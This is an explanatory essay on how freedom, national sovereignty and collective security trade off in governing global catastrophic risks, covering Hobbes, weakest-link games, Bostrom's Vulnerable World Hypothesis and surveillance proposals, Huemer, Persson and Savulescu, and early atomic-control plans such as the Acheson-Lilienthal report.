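# Freedom, national sovereignty and collective security in the governance of global risks

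## What is being traded, and by whom

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and uncontrolled artificial intelligence. Some of these are also existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Political philosophers disagree about what protection from these risks would require. Some hold that people must give up part of their freedom, and states part of their sovereignty, to an authority strong enough to prevent such catastrophes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, hypothesises that at some level of technology civilisation almost certainly faces devastation unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Others argue, as Immanuel Kant did in the eighteenth century, that a world authority could become a tyranny.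 Still others think it is a mistake to frame the question as a choice between freedom and safety.

"Freedom" and "sovereignty" each have two senses, and much of the disagreement depends on which one people mean. Writers also often treat two separate exchanges, between different parties, as one.

### Sovereignty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory. Authority means a right to command, not just the power to make people obey, so a gang that controls a town does not have authority over it. Supreme means that nobody inside the territory ranks higher. Pennsylvania has a government, courts and police, but the US Constitution stands above them, so Pennsylvania is not sovereign.

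Internal sovereignty is the final say over the people who live in a territory. A national parliament exercises it when it overrules a city council that has no higher body to appeal to. External sovereignty is independence from any outside authority, and it depends on recognition by other states. A government exercises it when it turns foreign inspectors away at the border. The Charter of the United Nations (1945) puts that recognition into law. Article 2(7) bars the organisation from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state".

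Scholars disagree about whether a state can give up only some of its sovereignty. The scholar Alan James held that a state either has sovereignty or does not. The usual reply is that an authority can be supreme over some matters and have no say over others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of many European Union members, which are still sovereign over defence but no longer over their currencies or trade policy. Putting pathogen laboratories under international control, for example, would likewise narrow the range of matters over which a state is sovereign without affecting the rest.

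### Freedom

On the more familiar idea of freedom, known as non-interference, people are free to the extent that nobody actually obstructs their choices. A traveller is free to travel if the border guards let her through, but not if they send her home. Thomas Hobbes gave an early version in *Leviathan* (1651), where a free man is one who is not hindered from doing what he has a will to do. Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century philosopher most closely associated with non-interference, objected that if freedom depended on what a person happens to want, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like his cell. On Berlin's version, a locked door therefore reduces people's freedom whether or not they want to go through it.

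Republican philosophers, who are named for a tradition going back to Rome and not for any party, think this still misses something. Their standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. Nobody interferes with the slave, yet it seems absurd to call him free, and more absurd to say that he grows freer as he gets better at keeping the master in a good mood. On the republican view, freedom is non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to obstruct one's choices, whether or not they use it. Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adapts Berlin's picture of open doors. If a doorkeeper can shut the doors at will, a person walks through them only with the doorkeeper's permission, even when they are all open.

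An objection dating back to William Paley in 1785 is that this is only a roundabout way of asking for reliable non-interference. Pettit answers that a reliably gentle master is still a master. It is hard to say who is right in the abstract, but the dispute matters less for institutions that might last for generations. Nobody can guarantee how officials not yet born will behave, so anyone who wants reliable non-interference from such institutions also has good reason to want checks on their power.

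Non-interference also has value in itself. Few people would want to join a community that regulated its members' lives down to the smallest detail, even if the rules were known and properly controlled, so that members suffered little domination.

The two measures can give opposite results for the same scheme. If a world agency could search any laboratory or home without anyone else's approval but almost never did, people would lose almost no freedom by the interference measure, but a great deal by the domination measure from the day the agency got the power. If inspectors visited every firm that makes DNA each month, under published rules and subject to courts that could stop them, the interference would be constant but the domination slight.

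### Why one state's carelessness is everyone's problem

Collective security is protection that many states or persons provide jointly because none can provide it alone. The idea is narrower in the United Nations Charter, where it covers joint measures against threats to the peace and acts of aggression. The broad sense is the relevant one for pandemics, because there may be no aggressor.

A cross-border externality, as economists use the term, is a good or bad effect that an action in one country has on people in another (*Multi-country collaboration in responding to global infectious disease threats*). Protection against a global catastrophe has such effects on everyone. No country can be excluded from the benefit, and one country's safety does not reduce another's. In *For the Good of the Globe*, the bioethicist Tess Johnson (2024) makes the familiar point that a self-interested state will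 therefore be tempted to free-ride, enjoying protection that others pay for.

The case for binding every state is much stronger for some protections than for others. Companies sell made-to-order DNA by post, and in 2017 a small gene cost between 100 and 300 dollars. Screening the orders could stop someone from assembling a dangerous pathogen. But Johnson points out that if even one country fails to screen properly, an attacker can release the pathogen there and it will spread to the rest. This makes screening a weakest-link problem. By contrast, one country with good laboratories can develop a new antibiotic for everybody.

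Alejandro Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, set out the weakest-link problem as a game. Each country *i* chooses a level of effort *qᵢ*, and its payoff is

Bᵢ(Q) − Cᵢ(qᵢ), where Q = min(q₁, …, qₙ).

Every country pays for its own effort, but the benefit depends only on the lowest effort any country makes. In the laboratory version, players pick a number from 1 to 7. If all pick 7, each earns 130. A player who picks 7 earns 10 if another player picks 1. A player who picks 1 earns 70 whatever the others do.

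Everyone does best when all choose 7, and nobody then gains by changing their choice. But when Caparrós and colleagues ran the experiment over repeated rounds, the average choice fell below 2 and the lowest came close to 1. Fear of other people's mistakes is enough to explain this. In a group of eight, picking 2 pays 80 if none of the other seven picks 1, and 60 otherwise. It therefore beats the guaranteed 70 from picking 1 only if the chance that all seven pick 2 or higher is above one half. If the seven act independently, each must be more than 90 per cent likely to do so. With 190 others, the required likelihood rises to about 99.6 per cent.

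Unlike strangers in a laboratory, states can talk, sign treaties and pay each other, and countries did manage to eradicate smallpox. Caparrós and Finus conclude that treaties can help, as can transfers to countries that would otherwise stop at a lower level of effort. The weakest-link game they study may also require less authority to solve than free-riding does. A free-rider would rather not contribute even if everyone else does, so something has to compel it. A country in a weakest-link game would gladly contribute if it could be sure the others would too, and inspections may be enough to reassure it.

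### The two bargains

In the first bargain, people give up liberty to a state in return for protection. Hobbes, who gave this bargain its classic form, began with people who have no government. They are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or joining with others. Each has reason to strike first, because waiting is dangerous. They can be at war without fighting all the time. Hobbes compared war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. Nobody can count on keeping a harvest, so nobody farms, builds or trades.

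Hobbes argued that people cannot escape the state of nature through promises alone, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words." Each must give up the right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that all the others do the same, because anyone who disarms alone leaves himself open to attack. In return, the sovereign keeps peace at home and organises defence against enemies abroad. The surrender is nearly total, but nobody can sign away the right to resist an attack on his life, and subjects have a duty to obey only as long as the sovereign can protect them.

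In the second bargain, states yield sovereignty to a body above them. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe hand the right to make war to a permanent congress that would guarantee their basic interests. This seems to apply Hobbes's argument for the state to states themselves, but Hobbes had declined to take that step. He agreed that sovereigns live in a state of war, watching each other like gladiators with weapons drawn. But he argued that this does not lead to the misery of masterless individuals, because sovereigns "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects". A farmer behind a guarded frontier can still plant and sell. Subjects therefore have much less to gain from a sovereign over sovereigns than lone individuals have from a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) records that Hobbes did think leagues between states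 lawful and useful while they last.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau was less comfortable with stopping at the state. He wrote that by forming states, people had prevented private wars only to start national ones a thousand times more terrible. Hobbes's reason for stopping there is a factual claim about what war between states does to the people inside them, and it would no longer hold if a war or a pandemic destroyed industry on both sides of the border. Johnson mentions that a Hobbesian reader might, for this kind of reason, think some global protections urgent enough to justify a world government.

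Hobbes also saw how easily people confuse the liberties at stake in the two bargains. The city of Lucca had the word LIBERTAS written on its turrets, but he observed that its citizens were no more exempt from serving the state than subjects in Constantinople. The word referred to the city's freedom from outsiders. A republican would object that it matters whether citizens control the power over them, and on the non-domination view it does. But a state's independence is still distinct from its people's freedom.

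Either bargain can happen without the other. When governments closed borders and restricted air travel during the COVID-19 pandemic, millions of people lost the freedom to move, but no state gave up any sovereignty. Jennifer Welsh, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, called such measures "emblematic exercises of sovereign power".

The euro is the reverse case. The states that adopted it gave up control of their own currencies, but a shopkeeper in Lyon can do with euros whatever she could do with francs. Whether she is now more exposed to unchecked power depends on how well the European Central Bank is held to account for its mandate, and the same is true of national central banks. A state's loss of sovereignty can even benefit its citizens, as when human-rights law stops a government from mistreating them. Sometimes a single measure restricts both states and individuals.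 For example, a treaty that required every state to screen DNA orders would take a decision away from governments and some privacy away from buyers.

### How much sovereignty each kind of institution takes

Many arrangements are possible between full independence and a single world state. The table lists the main ones from least to most demanding.

| Form | What a member state loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
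| Voluntary standards | Nothing; it may ignore them | Recommendations of the UN General Assembly |
| Treaty | The right to do what it has promised not to do | Biological Weapons Convention |
| Treaty with inspections | The right to keep outsiders away from the relevant sites | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Binding majority decisions | The right to refuse a decision it voted against | UN Security Council, for most states |
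| Federation | The final say on matters that belong to the centre | Pennsylvania in the United States |
| World state | The final say on everything | None |

The order is rough. A treaty that lets inspectors into weapons laboratories may constrain a government more than a majority vote on postal rates. A state can usually leave a treaty, whereas Pennsylvania cannot leave the United States. The last two forms also overlap, because world government means one political authority that can make and enforce law for all humanity, and a federation of every state on Earth would already be one. The final row is the version in which the former states keep no powers of their own.

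A large practical gap separates the second form from the third. The Biological Weapons Convention has 185 member states and, according to Johnson, a staff of four, with no means to check whether anyone complies. It lacks intrusive verification, which means inspecting sites, records or activities inside a state's territory.

A supranational authority is a body that can bind states by majority decision, including those that voted against. The United Nations Security Council is one for most of the world. All UN members agree under the Charter to carry out its decisions. Except on procedural matters, a decision needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but the Charter has no such rule for votes on enforcement,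 so a permanent member can veto action against itself.

Article 2(7) of the UN Charter protects states' domestic affairs, but this principle "shall not prejudice the application of enforcement measures under Chapter VII", which covers threats to the peace. Under that chapter, the Security Council first determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then order members to cut trade, transport and communications with the state concerned, and may use force if it judges such measures inadequate. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so how far the exception reaches into a country's internal affairs, including its arsenals and laboratories, depends on what at least nine Council members will vote for and none of the five permanent members will veto.

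## The argument that dangerous technology requires surveillance and global enforcement

The Security Council cannot find one person with a home laboratory, and it cannot act against a permanent member that uses its veto. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) argues that either gap could prove fatal. Most earlier calls for world government were about war between states, but Bostrom is just as worried about what private individuals might do, so he considers surveillance of everyone on Earth.

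After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom considers this lucky, and imagines that anyone could instead have caused a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Szilard might have kept quiet, but other physicists would soon have had the same idea. If the government had banned nuclear research, the dismissed researchers would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. After the first few cities had been destroyed, the police could have confiscated glass and batteries, but they would never have found them all. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, the authorities resort to paid informers, frequent raids on homes and even execution on the spot for possessing banned materials.

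### Bostrom's argument in steps

1. Inventing is like drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent anything.
2. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, but Bostrom puts this down to luck and not to care. If the urn contains one and people keep drawing, they will eventually pull it out.
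3. The world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States cannot police well enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are involved. And people and states have a wide range of motives: many are self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".
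4. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves this condition. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.
5. There are four ways out: restrict technological development, change people's motives, police far more effectively, or govern far more effectively at the global level.
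6. Restricting technology and changing motives offer only limited protection.
7. So anyone who takes the hypothesis seriously has a reason to want much stronger preventive policing and global governance.

Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. That share of humanity is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted a level of harm that could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He thinks people who value living in a sovereign state might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

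He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment starts a reaction that turns the Earth into "strange matter" |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | Whichever superpower strikes first can wipe out the other's arsenal |
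| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing a little damage | Greenhouse gases that warm the planet by 15 or 20°C |

Whether a technology counts as type 1 depends on how easy it is to use and how much destruction a single use causes. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom would expect civilisation to fall within a few years.

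For type 0, he cites a real miscalculation as a warning. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo thermonuclear test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing.

### Why he sets aside the milder remedies

Stopping all technological development would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere, and Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not justify making bombs easier to build. But this approach would only briefly delay the danger if adequate protection never arrives.

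Changing people's motives may reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose 8,000 people in the world would use a type 1 technology to kill as many others as they could, and a programme of moral education halves that number. The programme prevents devastation only if 8,000 attackers would have been enough and 4,000 are too few. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. It might take one, or several hundred who each destroy a city, so Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. If the number required is spread in this way between 1 and 8,000, the chance that it falls between 4,000 and 8,000 is ln 2 ÷ ln 8,000, or about 8 per cent. Bostrom himself estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut type 1 risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

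Motives matter more for type 2a, where a few governments hold the dangerous weapons. Two nuclear powers as friendly as Finland and Sweden would have little reason to strike first. Bostrom is again pessimistic about type 2b. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent of income might tempt half the world into a harmful practice. Making people twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, would help only where the saving fell between the two figures.

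### The neck camera and the delinquent state

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what preventive policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the footage as it arrives and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and software and human overseers monitor the officials. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion. He thinks it might even save money by reducing ordinary crime.

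According to *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025), machine learning already allows governments to monitor citizens much more closely and to intervene before people act. The paper warns that authorities may use these powers against behaviour that liberal rights would normally protect.

Better policing at home does little about type 2a, where states are the danger, and may even make it worse, since the states that fought the bloodiest wars were very good at taxing and conscripting their own people. For this type, Bostrom turns to global governance. If nuclear powers could win by striking first, a global authority could order them all to disarm and inspect them as intrusively as necessary, perhaps while keeping an arsenal of its own. He thinks that biological weapons, swarms of drones or artificial intelligence might one day create the same situation. The authority would have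 to prevail even against a great power's vital interests, so a Security Council with vetoes would not be enough. The hypothesis does not require the authority to be legitimate. Bostrom writes that a single superpower would do if it was dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency.

Some dangers would require both surveillance and global enforcement. If one malicious person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, policing would be a weakest-link problem, like DNA screening. Bostrom writes that a state which refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because it valued personal freedom too highly or its constitution protected privacy, would be "a delinquent member of the international community". He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it is well governed in other respects. If a global authority overruled such a state, its citizens would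 lose their privacy and its government could no longer decide whether to monitor them.

Bostrom doubts that the world can wait until a black ball appears. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that the nuclear danger was real, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A dangerous biological method could appear online and leave governments only hours or days to respond, whereas a surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. On the non-domination view, people would lose freedom as soon as the system was ready, unless they had some control over those who could turn it on. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests designing the system so that it works only with the permission of several independent parties and shows officials only what they need, but he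 leaves open how likely this is to succeed.

Bostrom claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason in favour of stronger surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He regards its truth as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. But the strength of the reason must also depend on how well the remedies would work. Bostrom does not recommend the Panopticon or a world government, and his paper offers no judgement on whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be good overall. He lists dangers of both. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone else blandly conventional. If a pernicious ideology captured a world government, the regime might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way.

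### False alarms and missed plotters

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million is 8,000 people among 8 billion. A detector that identified all 8,000 and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand would flag about 8 million innocent people, or about 1,000 for each person it correctly identified.

Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, a frightened public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. With an error rate of one in 1,000, this detector would put ten times as many innocent people in prison. To meet the public's standard, it could wrongly flag no more than one person in 10,000. Even at that rate, 800,000 innocent people would go to prison. These figures assume that the detector judges each person only once. If it judged everyone again each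 day at the original error rate, it would raise 8 million false alarms daily.

An alarm in the Panopticon need not lead to prison, because an official looks at the footage first. If officials wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in a thousand, 8,000 innocent people would still be flagged, one for each plotter. But this assumes that officials and software make unrelated mistakes. Both would be looking at the same evidence, such as a chemistry student holding a suspicious flask, and could misread it in the same way.

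The system must also catch almost everyone. If all 8,000 tried to use a weapon and the police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, eight would succeed. By the standards of this argument, that might be tolerable if each could destroy only one city. But such a system would be useless against pathogens that could kill billions in a single attack, which are the strongest argument for surveillance. To have even odds of stopping all 8,000, the police would need to stop each one with a probability of about 99.99 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent.

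### A libertarian's version

In *The Case for Tyranny*, Michael Huemer (2020) reaches a similar conclusion, although he is a libertarian philosopher who until then had seen no very strong arguments against libertarianism. The title is partly a joke, since he does not want to defend censorship or concentration camps. But he thinks there is a serious argument for "a pretty intrusive state", and he asks his readers for a good reply to it.

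Huemer starts from three premises about technology. It becomes more potent, so it can have larger effects. It becomes more efficient, so those effects take less money, time and skill. And it remains "pervertable", meaning that people can turn it to bad ends. For example, the energy that carries an airliner full of passengers over a long distance also made the attacks of 11 September 2001 possible. Huemer argues that if these trends continue long enough, a single person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily, and that at least one of 8 billion people will think it a good idea.

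To show why even tiny risks of extinction matter, he supposes that humanity could last another million years, with 8 billion people alive at any time and an average life of 80 years:

8,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 80 = 100 trillion future lives.

A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 100 million lives. This is a reason to take small risks seriously, but it does not favour surveillance in particular. If a surveillance state raised the risk of extinction by one in a million, perhaps because nobody could remove a reckless ruler, the expected loss would be the same.

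Huemer considers two less intrusive policies: banning only the most dangerous technologies and building defences against them. Bans have worked so far, he thinks, because there are few such technologies. As their number grows, governments may not know in advance what to ban or defend against. Attacking is also usually cheaper than defending. Huemer recounts that when the Soviet Union was considering a missile defence system, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara replied that America would simply build more missiles, because a given number of missiles costs less than a system to destroy them. The remaining option is to monitor everyone, especially government officials, closely enough for others to step in.

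Some of Huemer's readers objected that states are more dangerous than individuals. He answered that if everyone had the means to destroy humanity, he would be nearly certain of extinction within a year. If only the largest governments had the same technology, he thinks humanity would last far longer, because almost everyone wants to survive and large groups rarely act on the wishes of their strangest members. This is a convincing answer about who should hold a doomsday weapon, but we can infer much less from it about how a state with total surveillance would treat people it had no wish to kill.

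### Privacy and moral enhancement

Savulescu and Persson (2012) trace the danger to human psychology in *Unfit for the future*, an article drawn from their book of the same name. They argue that because morality evolved in groups of no more than about 150 people, we care most about those close to us, mistrust strangers and feel little responsibility for harm we cause together with millions of others.

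The two philosophers doubt that democracy can make up for this. According to the jury theorem, a majority of a very large electorate is almost certain to be right if each voter is right 51 per cent of the time. But if a bias towards the near future makes each voter slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is almost certain to be wrong.

Persson and Savulescu also think that harming people is much easier than benefiting them. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by ploughing into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. In a large population, a tiny fraction of malevolent people is therefore enough to threaten everyone.

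One of their proposals is to give up privacy. According to Kaj Sotala's *Book review* (2012), the book says people should be ready to do this to stop terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and dismisses the idea of a moral right to privacy in only four pages. The philosophical argument depends on a narrow definition. In *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu define such a right as a right that others do not acquire certain true beliefs about you. But acquiring a belief is not a voluntary action. *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy* (2022), their later defence of the argument, describes it as "to be caused to be in an internal state". On this view, people can have rights against how others get information, such as by burglary, and how they use it, such as for blackmail, but not against others knowing it. Persson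 and Savulescu give the example of the Christian God, who knows everything about everyone and is morally perfect. If merely knowing people's secrets violated their rights, such a being would be a contradiction, and it does not seem to be one.

Even if this is right, it does not justify the Panopticon. A compulsory neck camera is a way of getting information, and the two philosophers accept that the way information is obtained can violate rights. The example of God works because God would never misuse what he knows, and no government can guarantee that it won't. They also accept that the law may forbid stalking, because someone who follows a person for a long time probably has plans that the person would disapprove of. By the same reasoning, the law should limit a state that follows everybody.

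Sotala objects that privacy protects people whose harmless behaviour others would punish, such as gay people. Without privacy, people would censor themselves just in case, and behaviour that used to be normal would begin to look suspicious. He thinks the resulting unhappiness might easily outweigh the suffering from several nuclear terrorist attacks. That is a guess, and it leaves open whether surveillance would be justified to prevent a catastrophe that kills more than a billion people.

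The other proposal is moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or devices that affect the brain to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Persson and Savulescu at first wanted the treatment to be universal and compulsory because the people most likely to cause a catastrophe are the least likely to volunteer. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* notes that they have since moved away from that view.

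The philosopher John Harris replied that freedom depends on being able to know what is good and still not do it, and that moral enhancement would remove this ability. Persson and Savulescu answer that if people can be free even though something determines their choices, a treatment that makes them do what they already think good takes no freedom away. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines their choices, they argue, no treatment could be fully effective, so some freedom would always remain.

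This may show that people would still be free after treatment, but not that a state may force the treatment on them. A purely voluntary programme would probably miss the most dangerous people, and Bostrom estimates that even halving their number would remove only a small part of the type 1 risk. Better motives would also not prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which Harris mentions in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence is also a danger, and claim only that moral enhancement is necessary, not sufficient.

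### Are the premises true?

Nobody has measured the apocalyptic residual. To support his assumption, Bostrom cites Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons. But many violent groups want something they could not enjoy if civilisation collapsed, such as territory or a change of government, and deterrence or negotiation may work on them. Presumably fewer people want destruction for its own sake, and they would also need the competence to cause it.

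If only one person in a billion were like this, there would be eight such people in the world. The glass-and-battery bomb would no longer threaten civilisation as a whole, since that would take hundreds of attackers, but a pathogen that needed only one attacker still would. The detector's ratio of false alarms to plotters would also get worse, with 8 million false alarms, or a million for each plotter.

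In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a comment on a draft of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had seen no data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

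This evidence weakens Huemer's argument more than Bostrom's, because Huemer extrapolates from trends that he finds in almost all technology, while Bostrom needs only one exception. A contagious pathogen is a plausible candidate because it copies itself, and the damage need not depend on how much the attacker spends.

Persson and Savulescu use smallpox to illustrate how attack can outpace defence. The World Health Organization's eradication campaign took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas a coordinated release at major airports could start a global epidemic much faster. However, the attackers they imagine would have to get the virus from Russian or American stores. Guarding those stores is the kind of targeted control that Huemer expects to fail, but it has worked so far.

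Persson and Savulescu also mentioned Ebola. The vaccine they knew of worked in monkeys only if given within 30 minutes of exposure. In 2019 American and European regulators approved a vaccine that protects people against the deadliest strain if they receive it before exposure. So defence can catch up, although here it took 43 years from the discovery of the virus. Bostrom accepts that protective technology can end a period of vulnerability, but he worries about the time before it arrives and the possibility that for some weapons it never will.

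Hanson also criticises Bostrom's reasoning. Lawyers warn against changing the law to fit extreme cases, and he thinks the same may be true of policy for the future. It is very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against unlikely disasters that call for less. Bostrom looks for overlooked benefits of stronger governance but says little about its drawbacks because, he says, they are already well known. Hanson replies that there may be overlooked drawbacks too. He would focus on improving governance so that people can have more of the benefits without the drawbacks.

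The hypothesis also assumes that technological development continues. Bostrom is surely right that nobody will stop all of it, but people can leave some technologies alone or restrict who may use them. He suggests several such restrictions himself. A few closely monitored firms could make DNA for everyone, so nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. Governments could license amateur biologists and check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. These measures would also need international enforcement, because an attacker could move to the country with the weakest rules. But they would involve inspecting firms and laboratories, without intruding on most people's daily lives.

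Bostrom thinks such measures would cover only some dangers, and perhaps only temporarily. Whether they are enough depends largely on whether the most destructive technologies continue to require something scarce. Governments can track enriched uranium, and perhaps DNA synthesis machines, without watching everyone, but they could not do the same for glass and batteries if those were all a weapon required.

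## The argument that states can no longer protect their people alone

Because uranium is scarce, the United States could propose in 1946 that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of every country's nuclear industry. The proposal responded to the danger from governments, not from lone attackers. Hobbes had argued that subjects must obey their sovereign only as long as it can protect them, and he thought states could do this well enough without a ruler above them. This was much harder to believe after Hiroshima, because a single aircraft could now destroy a capital. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues wrote in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) that experts accepted almost without reservation that no adequate military defence existed.

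If protection is what justifies a state's supreme authority, a state that cannot protect its people has lost at least part of that justification. It may keep some, since a government that cannot stop an atomic bomb can still keep the peace at home. The case for moving authority to a higher body also depends on whether that body would protect people any better, and most of the disagreement is about that.

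### One government with all the bombs

Albert Einstein had favoured a world government since before the atomic bomb existed. In *Control of Atomic Bomb* (1945), he wrote that wars were inevitable as long as sovereign nations possessed great power, and that atomic energy had only made this old problem more urgent. He thought an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity but did not expect it to wipe out civilisation.

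The following year he called for a world government that would settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision. It would have a constitution approved by governments and nations, and "the sole disposition of offensive weapons" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He added that a nation counts as peace-loving only if it is ready to hand over its military force to international authorities (reproduced in Global Governance Forum's *Albert Einstein*).

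Einstein did not think this would be safe. In *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), he wanted the United Nations to have its own armed forces and atomic bombs, solely to deter an atomic attack by an aggressor or by "rebellious nations". In another passage, reprinted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he ruled out any right to secede and accepted that civil war was a possible result. This is a large concession, because an atomic war between a world government and a rebel member could kill as many people as one between two states.

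The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that science was destabilising society in general, and that people would have to accept "vast upheavals and appalling suffering" unless the world met four conditions. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, lists them:

1. A single world government has a monopoly on military force.
2. There is enough economic equality to end envy.
3. Birth rates are low everywhere, so that the world's population is stable.
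4. Everyone has room for initiative in work and play, and as much power as possible over their own life.

Sundaram notes that Russell saw world government as the foundation for the other three. So Russell thought a world government would make individual freedom possible, whereas many of its critics expected it to take freedom away.

Emery Reves went further in *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), an influential attack on the nation-state. He argued that nation-states take money from more important needs, keep the world in mistrust and fear, and build war machines that eventually cause war. "The modern Bastille is the nation-state", he wrote, whether its jailers are conservative, liberal or socialist. But much of what he describes comes from rivalry between armed states, and disarming them might end it without abolishing states' other functions.

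### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy. The committee asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their plan is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The consultants started by looking for a way to make inspection work, but unanimously concluded that inspection alone would fail. Producing atomic energy for peaceful use and producing it for bombs involve many of the same steps, so a ban on bombs would depend largely on governments keeping their word. Inspectors would have to know as much as the people they were inspecting, since they could not look for a type of factory they had never heard of. A single plant for enriching uranium would need about 300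 inspectors. They would have to question individuals of any rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would want such dreary work. They also thought that each country's suspicion of the others would give it a strong reason to cheat.

The consultants therefore proposed that nations give up the dangerous activities altogether. An Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material, while states and companies could still run research reactors and power stations under licence. This would make violations much easier to recognise, because an inspector who found anyone other than the Authority enriching uranium would not have to work out why. The consultants pointed out that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Bostrom imagined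 a similar case 73 years later, in which the materials included glass and a battery.

They also planned in case the scheme failed. The Authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country would have a decisive lead if governments seized the plants on their own soil.

A state would lose more sovereignty under this plan than under a treaty with inspections, since an outside body would own factories on its territory. But its citizens might well keep more freedom, because far fewer inspectors would question scientists and students about their work.

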